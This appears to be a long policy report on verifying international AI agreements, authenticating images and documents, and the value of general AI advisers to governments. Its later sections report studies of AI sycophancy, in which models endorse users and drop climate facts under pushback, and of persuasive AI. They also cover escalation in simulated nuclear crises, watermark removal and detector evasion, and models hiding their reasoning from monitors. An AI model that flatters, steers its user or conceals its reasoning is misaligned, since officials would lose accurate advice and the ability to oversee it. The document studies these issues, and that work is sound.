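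The other precedent is nuclear safeguards, which check that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and from Euratom, its counterpart within the EU, review video from cameras inside nuclear installations. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that cuts the events Euratom inspectors need to review closely from 700 in six months to 11. The centre, the European Commission's research service, built the tool and says the tool still detects everything that matters. For a treaty, how many relevant events a tool misses matters more than how much time it saves, because nobody closely reviews the footage it discards.

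*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that inspectors use to train a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because objects and activities vary so much between facilities. This suggests that monitoring AI would also take a lot of local work. Data centres are more alike than nuclear plants, but their chips, cooling and power supplies differ, and these change with every generation of hardware.

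The IAEA is at an earlier stage with some of these tools. Its *Emerging Technologies Workshop* reports that AI already helps to analyse information and review surveillance footage. Checks on spent fuel are more demanding, and *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) found that AI sometimes matched traditional instruments but was not accurate enough to work autonomously. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a training exercise that used more general image models, which inspectors can direct with typed descriptions.

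### Estimating computing power from above

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling equipment is the most useful clue in a satellite image. A 10 MW site needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also lists backup generators and substations as features that distinguish AI data centres. Epoch AI finds many sites through news reports and building permits, partly with AI search tools, and then uses images to work out when each building was finished.

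Images are much less useful for finding smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 H100s can fit inside a 12-metre container. They caution that the 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis of public images and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

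Epoch AI's work on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows what outsiders can learn about a large data centre in a country that does not invite inspectors. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts that computing power at roughly 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

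The researchers judge which buildings are running by looking for coloured streaks that moving fan blades leave in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers, and parked cars. They left the northern part of the campus out of the AI estimate because it lacks the cooling that AI chips need. Chip numbers are harder to determine. Epoch AI starts with each building's reported or estimated capacity and multiplies it by 76%, the share of racks reported to be in use across the wider development zone.

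That percentage may be wrong for Huawei's buildings. If every rack were full, the same method would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents, or 9% of Colossus 2. If half were full, it would give about 53,000, or 5%. Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 by either estimate. But if a treaty capped sites at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the estimate could fall above or below the cap, depending on how full the racks were assumed to be.

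The estimate also depends on which buildings are operating and on the type of chip. It rose from 41,000 to 81,000 between May and August 2026, when the researchers judged that one more building had started up. Epoch AI thinks Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which need about 2 kW to do the work of one H100, while a site using H100s needs about 1 kW per chip. If the same 170 MW supplied H100s, the site would have about twice the computing power, but the buildings might look the same from above.

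404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its coverage misses many sites below 100 MW, which together could hold a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI also says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. A treaty verifier would have the same problem detecting banned training, since cooling towers look the same whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions.

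### Proposals and working parts

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to run computations on private data. An article in Lawfare explains that one party could run agreed code on its secret records and prove the result to the other party without showing the records. For example, a company could prove that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing how the model works.

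However, *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rivals would each fear that the other's spies had tampered with a shared chip, but could accept physical inspection. If so, power meters outside the building would be easier to agree on than monitors inside the chips. The meters' readings are also harder for an operator to falsify, because they never pass through the operator's software.

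*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on detecting rogue data centres. Small sites are hard to find, which supports this advice. If a treaty can account for nearly every new chip from the factory onwards, the search for hidden sites only has to cover chips sold earlier. The paper also warns that it may be very hard to design checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

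The strictest of the detailed proposals is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would limit the speed of connections between chips so that they could run existing models but not train large new ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Groups near that threshold are far too small to find from the air, so the draft depends on chip records, inspections and whistleblowers.

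Koopmanschap and Barten think a treaty could start with inspectors who have constant access to monitored sites, and reduce their presence as the technology improves. Operators would have to turn off any site if nobody could tell what it was doing. Their analysis leaves out politics and commercial secrecy, either of which could rule out constant access long before technology became the obstacle.

The table shows how much of the technology exists.

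| Component | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite monitoring of large sites | In use by private researchers |
| Tracing chips to their owners | Done for about 78% of frontier AI chips |
| Probe on a single chip's power supply | Tested on one chip |
| Software that finds training in a facility's power use | Tested on simulated data |
| Data centre that both sides can verify | Proposed |
| Right to inspect a foreign AI data centre | No US-China agreement provides it |

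IFP recommends that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to fill some of these gaps, starting with test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. The field is small. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

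The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, do not yet have an agreement that would need this kind of verification. Their talks on AI grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the talks as vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification, because the two countries are also competing over chips and military uses of AI.

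Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but it did produce a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, except that the Americans call AI "super intelligence", the president's preferred term. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither passage sets a limit that anyone could verify.

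The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said only that AI should stay under human control. AI forecasters have put the chance of a verified treaty to slow AI at 1% to 2%.

Some of the groundwork does not need a treaty. Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission, and IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring foreign computing power. The two governments could also use their dialogue to exchange lists of data centres above 100 MW and compare them with what each has already found. This would reveal few secrets and give both sides a first measurement of how much their methods miss. If one side flagged a suspicious site, it could use the incident channel to ask for an explanation before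 making an accusation.

### From a flag to a finding of violation

The nuclear agreements keep data processing separate from judgement. Under the test-ban treaty, the data centre in Vienna supplies data and analysis, and the member states decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors report what they find, and the agency's board of governors decides whether a country has broken its obligations. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, more than two years after the agency first reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The delay was mostly over how to respond diplomatically, a question that better software would not have settled.

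An AI agreement would need a similar division, partly because the meaning of a flag depends on how common cheating is. Suppose two independent signals each detect 99% of violators and falsely flag 1% of compliant sites, and both flag the same site. The chance that the site is a violator is about 50% if one site in 10,000 is cheating, 91% if 10 are, and 99% if 100 are. A government that distrusts its rival could therefore be far more certain of a violation than a neutral country looking at the same output, and the software cannot determine whose assumption about cheating is right.

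Governments also have to decide how to weigh missed violations against false alarms. The engineers who tuned NET-VISA treated a missed event as ten times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, a flag is worth following up if its chance of being real is above one in eleven. A single signal gives roughly that chance in the example of 10,000 sites. This may justify an inspection, but an accusation that could end the treaty would need much stronger evidence.

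Some disputes would be about the rules. A power meter may show that a site trained a model for three weeks, but the parties still have to agree on whether abandoned attempts count towards the ceiling, or whether exceeding it by 5% because of a counting error is a violation. Others would be about the evidence, since an accused party can claim that the logs or photographs are forged.

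## Can governments establish which images, recordings and documents are authentic?

Governments can often confirm where a file came from if its maker wanted them to. They can rarely prove whether an unmarked file is genuine or fake, and most files that reach officials are unmarked. A leaked test report or a photograph of an undeclared data centre will probably arrive with no record of its origin, whether or not it is genuine.

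| Method | Question it answers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata, such as the C2PA standard | Who signed this file, and what did they record about its origin and edits? | A camera or program that signs, and a route that keeps the record |
| Watermarks, such as Google's SynthID | Did a cooperating AI company's tool make this? | A tool that adds the mark, and a checker that can read it |
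| Detectors | Does this look like AI output? | Similar fakes in the detector's training data |

None of these methods can show that a file's content is true. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) distinguish a file's history from its authenticity, which includes whether it truthfully represents real events. For example, a real photograph of a staged scene can have a complete and accurate record of its history.

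### How each method works

C2PA is a standard developed by an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Users see its records under the name Content Credentials. When a C2PA camera takes a picture, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's data, and uses a secret key to sign the hash and a statement of how the picture was made. Anyone can recompute the hash and check the signature against the camera's certificate. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own signed entry for each change.

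A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, the AI tool makes tiny changes throughout the picture that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. In text, the model picks certain words slightly more often. In a simplified scheme, a secret key marks half the vocabulary as preferred at each point, and the model picks preferred words 60% of the time instead of 50%. A 200-word text would then contain about 120 preferred words, and ordinary text would contain at least that many by chance about 0.3% of the time. A 50-word text would contain about 30, which ordinary text would reach about 10% of the time. Short memos are therefore hard to identify, and paraphrasing or translating a text can remove the pattern.

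Detectors work without cooperation from whoever made the file. Developers train a detector on genuine and fake examples, and the detector then scores how much a new file resembles the fakes.

### One photograph's route to a ministry

Suppose an engineer uses Google's Pixel 10 Pro to photograph racks of undeclared AI chips, and the picture eventually reaches a ministry.

It is still unusual for a phone to digitally sign the photographs it takes. The first consumer camera to do so, Leica's M11-P, came out in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A signature does not rule out a fake, since a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image.

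A signed photograph can carry a false location. C2PA lets a device leave some data outside the signature so that users can remove private details later. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the Pixel 10 Pro left GPS coordinates unsigned. They changed the location in a test photograph, and an approved checker displayed the false location without any warning. The location may be the most important part of a picture of a secret data centre.

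The engineer then sends the picture to a journalist, who posts it. Screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the credential. If the ministry gets a copy from social media, it will usually have no credential to check.

Even if the ministry gets the original file, it can be misled about the date. The signature covers the picture and an optional timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can replace the timestamp, so an old photograph could look as if the camera had signed it last week.

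Checkers can also give different results for the same image. After Nikon revoked the Z6 III's certificate in November 2025, Adobe's checker still accepted the signature on Horshack's AI image, while another approved checker rejected it. Neither reported the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy.

Finally, the record may expire in the ministry's archive. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's C2PA pilot passed the checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

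Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works at the US National Security Agency, advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Most of the faults they found look fixable, and Google and the coalition behind C2PA had adopted some of their suggestions by early 2026. The study shows that attacks exploiting these faults are possible, but not how often they happen. A valid credential is still useful evidence that a casual forger did not fake a file, but it is much weaker evidence that a foreign intelligence service did not.

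### Why a missing credential proves nothing

Suppose an official thinks a photograph is equally likely to be genuine or fake. If 5% of genuine photographs carry a valid credential and no fakes do, a missing credential raises the chance of a fake from 50% to only about 51%. If 90% of genuine photographs carried one, a missing credential would raise the chance to about 91%.

Much authentic content on the public internet is unsigned, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery. A government can make it stronger evidence on channels it controls. If an education ministry signed every instruction it sent to schools, and schools checked the signatures, an unsigned instruction would be strong evidence of forgery.

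### Do platforms keep the records and show them?

Platforms are labelling more AI content than they did a year ago, but the audits are small and their results are uneven. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that five platforms had labelled 169 of its 516 AI posts. Around the same time, the Washington Post posted one video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. None kept the video's Content Credentials, and only YouTube gave any indication of where it came from, according to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database. In March 2026, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* again found inconsistent results, using more than 200 images and videos.

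Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues ran a similar test on 21 September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). They generated 17 files with ten AI tools, made 59 uploads across four platforms, and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's March 2026 audit | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
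| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The rise may partly reflect the choice of AI tools, since Indicator used only tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and labelling rates vary widely between tools. In September, the platforms labelled all seven uploads made with Google's Gemini but only one of seven made with Kling AI, though both tools had put AI metadata in their files.

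Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the metadata was missing when they downloaded their posts. The marks that Google's and OpenAI's checkers detect were still readable, so a ministry should run those checkers even on a file that has no credential.

The same study examined real posts from searches on topics such as war, floods and elections. Experts identified 43 deepfakes among 400 posts, and only 14 of them (33%) had a platform label. The true share of deepfakes with labels may be lower, because the experts counted only clear cases and probably missed the best fakes.

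### How well do watermarks and detectors work?

The September uploads are encouraging evidence that watermarks survive ordinary compression, though only three of the ten tools used SynthID. Watermarks are much less resistant to deliberate removal. In 2023, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues tested RivaGAN, a particularly sturdy watermark. Ordinary edits such as compression removed at most 3% of the marks, but regenerating each picture with an AI model removed 93–99%. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported removing SynthID from 79% of their test images, a figure Google disputed. Watermarks are therefore good at identifying AI images that people share carelessly, but they do little to stop someone who wants to hide an image's origin.

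Detectors do far worse on fakes in circulation than on laboratory test sets. In a 2025 study, Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more likely to be fake than a random genuine file, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts.

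Fakes and detectors have both changed since 2024, but more recent evidence is not reassuring. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI-content detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them. Human experts struggle too. In the study of real posts, five posts that the experts had marked as unclear or apparently genuine carried an AI label. A detector's score may justify a closer look at a file, but it is too weak to support an accusation against another government.

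### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. Under an amendment, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

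A separate duty requires people and organisations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose visibly that they have done so, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. For the largest social media platforms, EU law lists labels as one possible way to reduce risks but does not strictly require them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. By 18 November 2026 it had 266 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Few are public bodies. Two of them, the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania, signed the part about labelling what they publish, which does not help them check what they receive. The code also covers text, and Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text generated by Claude,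 according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

China and California also have marking laws. California's, as passed in 2025, goes further than the EU's by requiring large platforms to show provenance data from January 2027, forbidding them to knowingly remove it, and requiring makers of new cameras and phones to offer signing from 2028. If companies comply, a missing credential will gradually become more informative.

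These laws bind companies, and a forger can choose tools from companies that ignore them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, describes a Chinese operation that forged documents and impersonated US officials, partly with models running on its own computers. OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that a probably Russian operation had used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

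### The forged documents of "Dark Clark"

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America, which the company named Dark Clark. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) adds that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors and less often to produce fakes.

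Provenance tools would have caught little of this.

| What the operators produced | What the tools could have shown |
|---|---|
| Fake leaked documents | That AI wrote the words, if ChatGPT had watermarked them and the mark had survived copying |
| Audio recordings made from scripts | Nothing if a person read the script aloud, or possibly a watermark if a cooperating company's AI voice did |
| Emails posing as education authorities | Nothing, unless the real authorities signed their messages |
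| Articles by a front research centre | Nothing suspicious, because real researchers did much of the work |

Even a readable AI watermark on a leaked document would not have settled whether it was forged, because civil servants use AI to draft real memos. The research centre is a harder case because the deception was about who paid for the research, which no image or text analysis can detect. The centre published more than 60 articles, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026), and its staff apparently did not know that they were working for Russians.

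The forged emails did the most visible damage and were among the simplest fakes. On 21 May, schools in Peru received instructions to hold short events honouring three Ukrainian political figures. BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту* reports that the fraud was discovered only two months later, after the Ukrainian embassy officially enquired and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. In Ecuador, some schools obeyed a similar email and held a ceremony of loyalty to the president and Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater. Phoning the ministry would have exposed either message on the first day.

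OpenAI cautioned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI knew about the documents only because the operators had used its service. An operator with an open-weight model would have left no such record.

Some deceptions involve no file to check. Biddle (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters* that in November 2026, Russian pranksters posing as a Ukrainian official talked to OpenAI's national security staff.

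### Dismissing what is true

Fakes also give people a way to deny genuine evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. In April 2023, for example, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu said two leaked recordings of his voice were fabricated. Experts consulted by the news site Rest of World thought one of them was authentic.

The best evidence on whether politicians benefit from denying true reports comes from survey experiments that Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Politicians who falsely called reports of a scandal misinformation gained support among people who had read about the scandal, but mostly not among people who had seen a video of it. Realistic AI video was rare at the time, so video may be easier to deny now. The results also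 suggest that leaked documents were already easy to deny.

Provenance tools can strengthen these denials. An executive who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can point to an expired credential, or to two approved checkers that disagree. An opponent could also sharpen the photograph with an AI tool and circulate the copy, which would carry an accurate but misleading watermark. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when human-made work gets an AI label.

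Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI labels can also reduce belief in true claims and increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label. As long as two-thirds of the deepfakes on sensitive topics go unlabelled, officials who treat an unlabelled post as probably real will often be wrong.

The ministry should ask for the original file of the engineer's photograph and for other pictures taken within the same few minutes, because a consistent set is harder to fake than a single picture. It can then compare the building in the photograph with satellite images and electricity records, which a treaty verifier would also use. If the photograph's credential is valid, officials should save dated copies of the results from several checkers, because the credential may have expired by the time the company denies that the photograph is real.

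## Would only a general AI adviser be good enough?

The strict claim that governments will fail without a general AI adviser is hard to find in print. The closest published argument is in Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten. He hopes that "super-smart AI advisors" will tell people what to do, which policies to vote for and where different strategies would lead, and that this might improve humanity's chances of coming through the arrival of advanced AI intact. He doesn't claim that narrower tools would be useless. There is still a strong case for general advisers, based on the work that separate tools leave to officials.

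### The work between the tools

Even if the official advising on a licensing law has all four bounded tools, someone still has to decide what to ask them. The most important question might be whether requiring a licence for public releases would lead companies to keep their best models for internal use. The official could get accurate answers from a forecasting tool to every question they asked about public releases and never think to ask that one.

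Someone also has to combine the evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is hiding a large training run, and three tools each find a clue that is three times as likely if the run exists as if it doesn't. One clue raises the chance to 25%, which might not prompt anyone to act. All three raise it to 75%, if they are independent. Three offices with one tool each might never combine the clues, but an adviser that reads all three outputs could.

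A bounded tool can compare a licence with no licence, but a general model could suggest other options, such as a licence that expires after two years or one that covers only internal use. It could also redraft the plan when circumstances change. Any plan for AI licensing written in May 2026 needed rewriting in June, when the US restricted two Anthropic models. Officials have little time for such work, and Forethought warns that AI progress may become too fast for humans to keep up with.

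*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models appeal to military planners because they can take in more documents and run many more war games than people can, and produce ideas without human emotion. The paper also warns that speed and a lack of emotion may be weaknesses in a crisis, and that interpreting an adversary's intentions requires human insight.

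### The case for narrower tools

The main advantage of a bounded tool is that a government can find out how good it is. It can compare a forecast with what happened, or send inspectors to a flagged data centre. Advice on what to do can rarely be judged clearly, because nobody sees what the rejected option would have led to and officials disagree about what counts as success. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* reports that a screening of 79,954 research records found only 12 papers that evaluate AI for statecraft, seven of which used stand-ins such as the board game *Diplomacy*. Governments may have classified tests, but outsiders cannot check them.

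A system with a narrow output also has fewer ways to steer its user. A forecasting tool that returns 18% and a list of sources can be wrong, but a system that writes a twelve-page memo can also sway the user through what it leaves out and which option it puts first.

Responsibility is also clearer with a forecasting tool than with a general adviser. A minister who receives a probability still has to make the decision. If an AI recommends the decision, the minister can blame the AI, and its supplier can reply that it only gave advice. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) states the wider concern in its subtitle, "Unmonitorable AI Undermines Accountability". Finally, a tool that can only read documents cannot send an email or change a file.

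Two well-known designs try to keep these advantages in very capable systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. He proposes "Comprehensive AI Services", in which many systems each perform tasks and together cover everything a general intelligence could do. A government would have one service for forecasting and another for drafting laws, with no single system in charge.

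Drexler wrote his report before general language models became the usual starting point for AI products. Many readers took it to describe separate models, each trained for one task. Today the drafting service and the forecasting service may be the same model with different instructions, in which case only the surrounding software separates them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" whose limits would come from its training. The training would reward it for explaining the world, not for pleasing people or achieving goals in it. One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could also estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was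 too high.

To stop its forecasts from influencing events, the system could forecast what would happen if it did not exist. In the earlier example, an accident has a 40% chance if officials do nothing and a 10% chance if they act. Such a system could forecast 40% without predicting how the government would respond to the forecast. The official would need to ask a second question to get the 10%.

Scientist AI is a research plan, and nobody has shown that it can match ordinary models. It is useful here because it separates three things that the term "general adviser" combines: the range of questions a system can answer, whether it recommends a course of action, and whether it can act. A Scientist AI could answer questions on any subject without recommending actions or being able to take them. Most of the arguments for a general adviser depend on the range of questions it can answer, and most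 of the dangers come from its recommendations and its ability to act.

### Forethought's middle position

Forethought's three designs are closer to what an agency could build now. One is constant forecasting that is as easy to get as a web search. Another is automated investigation of public sources, with a database of facts about people and organisations, software that relates each news story to those facts, and a summary of the likely motives.

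The third, scenario planning on demand, does the most to replace a general adviser. A user describes a situation and a possible policy. The system picks out the main actors, has a model play each one, and uses a "game master" to judge the effects of their decisions. It runs the scenario hundreds of times and reports how often each outcome occurred and what it depended on.

Errors by the game master would affect every run. Suppose US-China talks have an 80% chance of surviving each of five rounds, which gives them about a 33% chance of surviving all five. If the game master assumes 90% a round, the talks will survive in about 59% of simulations. With 500 runs, the margin of error from chance would be only about 4 points either way, so the estimate would look precise despite being about 26 points too high.

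Forethought suggests that good forecasts could inform the game master's judgements. In the example, a forecasting system with a track record on diplomatic questions would supply the 80% figure. This would help with events that resemble past ones, but nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030.

In a comment on Forethought's designs, the foresight practitioner who doubted that people read scenario reports also worried about how automation would affect officials. Senior British civil servants often receive training in thinking about possible futures, and automation could make that training look like an unnecessary expense. Officials could also come to accept the computer's four options as the only ones. A general adviser would carry the same danger, probably to a greater degree because it would take over more of the work.

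### How researchers have tested AI advice

The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers nuclear policy. It uses 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, with different countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight models answered every prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers. They chose from fixed options, such as threatening conventional force or using nuclear weapons.

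Nobody graded the choices as right or wrong, because experts do not agree on the right answers. The researchers measured how stable the answers were instead. In the crisis scenarios:

- The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE, a Chinese model, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.
- All five runs of a model agreed on only 43% of prompts.
- Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.
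- Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share for three models.

A model that gave its usual answer 84% of the time on every prompt would give the same answer in all five runs on about 42% of prompts, so the 43% does not mean that the answers were close to random. At least four of that model's runs would agree on about 82% of prompts. The actual figure was 67%, which suggests that the models were steady on some questions and very unsteady on others. An official who asked a question only once could not tell which kind it was.

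Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that different advice for different countries may be reasonable, since countries differ in their alliances and weapons. The study therefore cannot show that any model gives bad advice. It tested models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and companies have released stronger ones since.

Other tests also found that advice depends on the setting. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found that models in simulated nuclear crises predicted their opponents' moves and reasoned about credibility and reputation. But Claude Sonnet 4 was patient in open-ended scenarios and took nuclear gambles when it faced a deadline. Real crises often have deadlines, so a test without one could make an adviser look safer than it is. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often gave China and Russia less escalatory advice than they gave the US and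 Britain. It judged unmodified models a high risk for such decisions.

Tests of ordinary policy advice have had better results. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) had three older models, including GPT-4o, write recommendations from the evidence in reports. Human raters judged most of the recommendations highly relevant and well written, and subject experts judged most of them actionable. These ratings measure whether a recommendation seems sensible to a reader, not whether it would have worked or whether the model missed a better one.

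### Persuasion

A general adviser that talks to officials could also change their minds for bad reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI moved them 4.6 points further, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

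The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

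An official reading a long, fact-filled memo is in a similar position, though the experiment differs from advice in important ways. The researchers told the AI to persuade, the participants were members of the public, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again a median of ten months later. This is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about a minister who decides the same day they read the memo.

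Word limits are a sensible safeguard, but they won't stop a company from choosing which positions its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues see that choice as a source of power for suppliers. In AI governance it is a direct conflict of interest, because a general adviser on licensing would probably run on a model from one of the companies that would need a licence.

### Flattery

An adviser can also mislead officials by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery.

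AI advice on policy has shown a similar problem. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (November 2026) reported on a study by UNESCO and University College London, which found that users could quickly talk popular models into abandoning established scientific facts about climate change. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) described the same tendency as a warning against relying on AI to guide climate policy. A minister who disliked the evidence could push back until the adviser agreed.

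Flattery can mislead without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes it as a biased choice of evidence that leaves out whatever would contradict the user. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a licence would reduce accidents. The adviser supplies three favourable studies, each of which would be 70% likely to appear if the licence worked and 30% likely if it didn't. An official who takes them at face value becomes 95% confident. But if the adviser searched only for favourable studies, it could have found three whether or not the licence worked, and the official should have stayed at 60%.

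It is less clear how much flattery changes decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 1,500 people on 30 kinds of decision, many of them standard problems from economics. The AI slanted its advice towards each person's first inclination, but their final decisions were not distorted to match. Those problems are narrower than most policy choices, and the participants had no staff or party to please. Still, the experiment shows that slanted advice doesn't necessarily lead to worse decisions.

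Officials can reduce the risk by leaving their own view out of the question and asking for the best evidence on each side. They could also ask twice, once as a supporter of the policy and once as an opponent, and treat any change in the adviser's factual claims as a warning.

### Hidden reasoning

Officials would like to know whether the reasons in a memo are the ones that produced the recommendation. One way to check is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make frontier models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* adds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better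 control what their reasoning shows.

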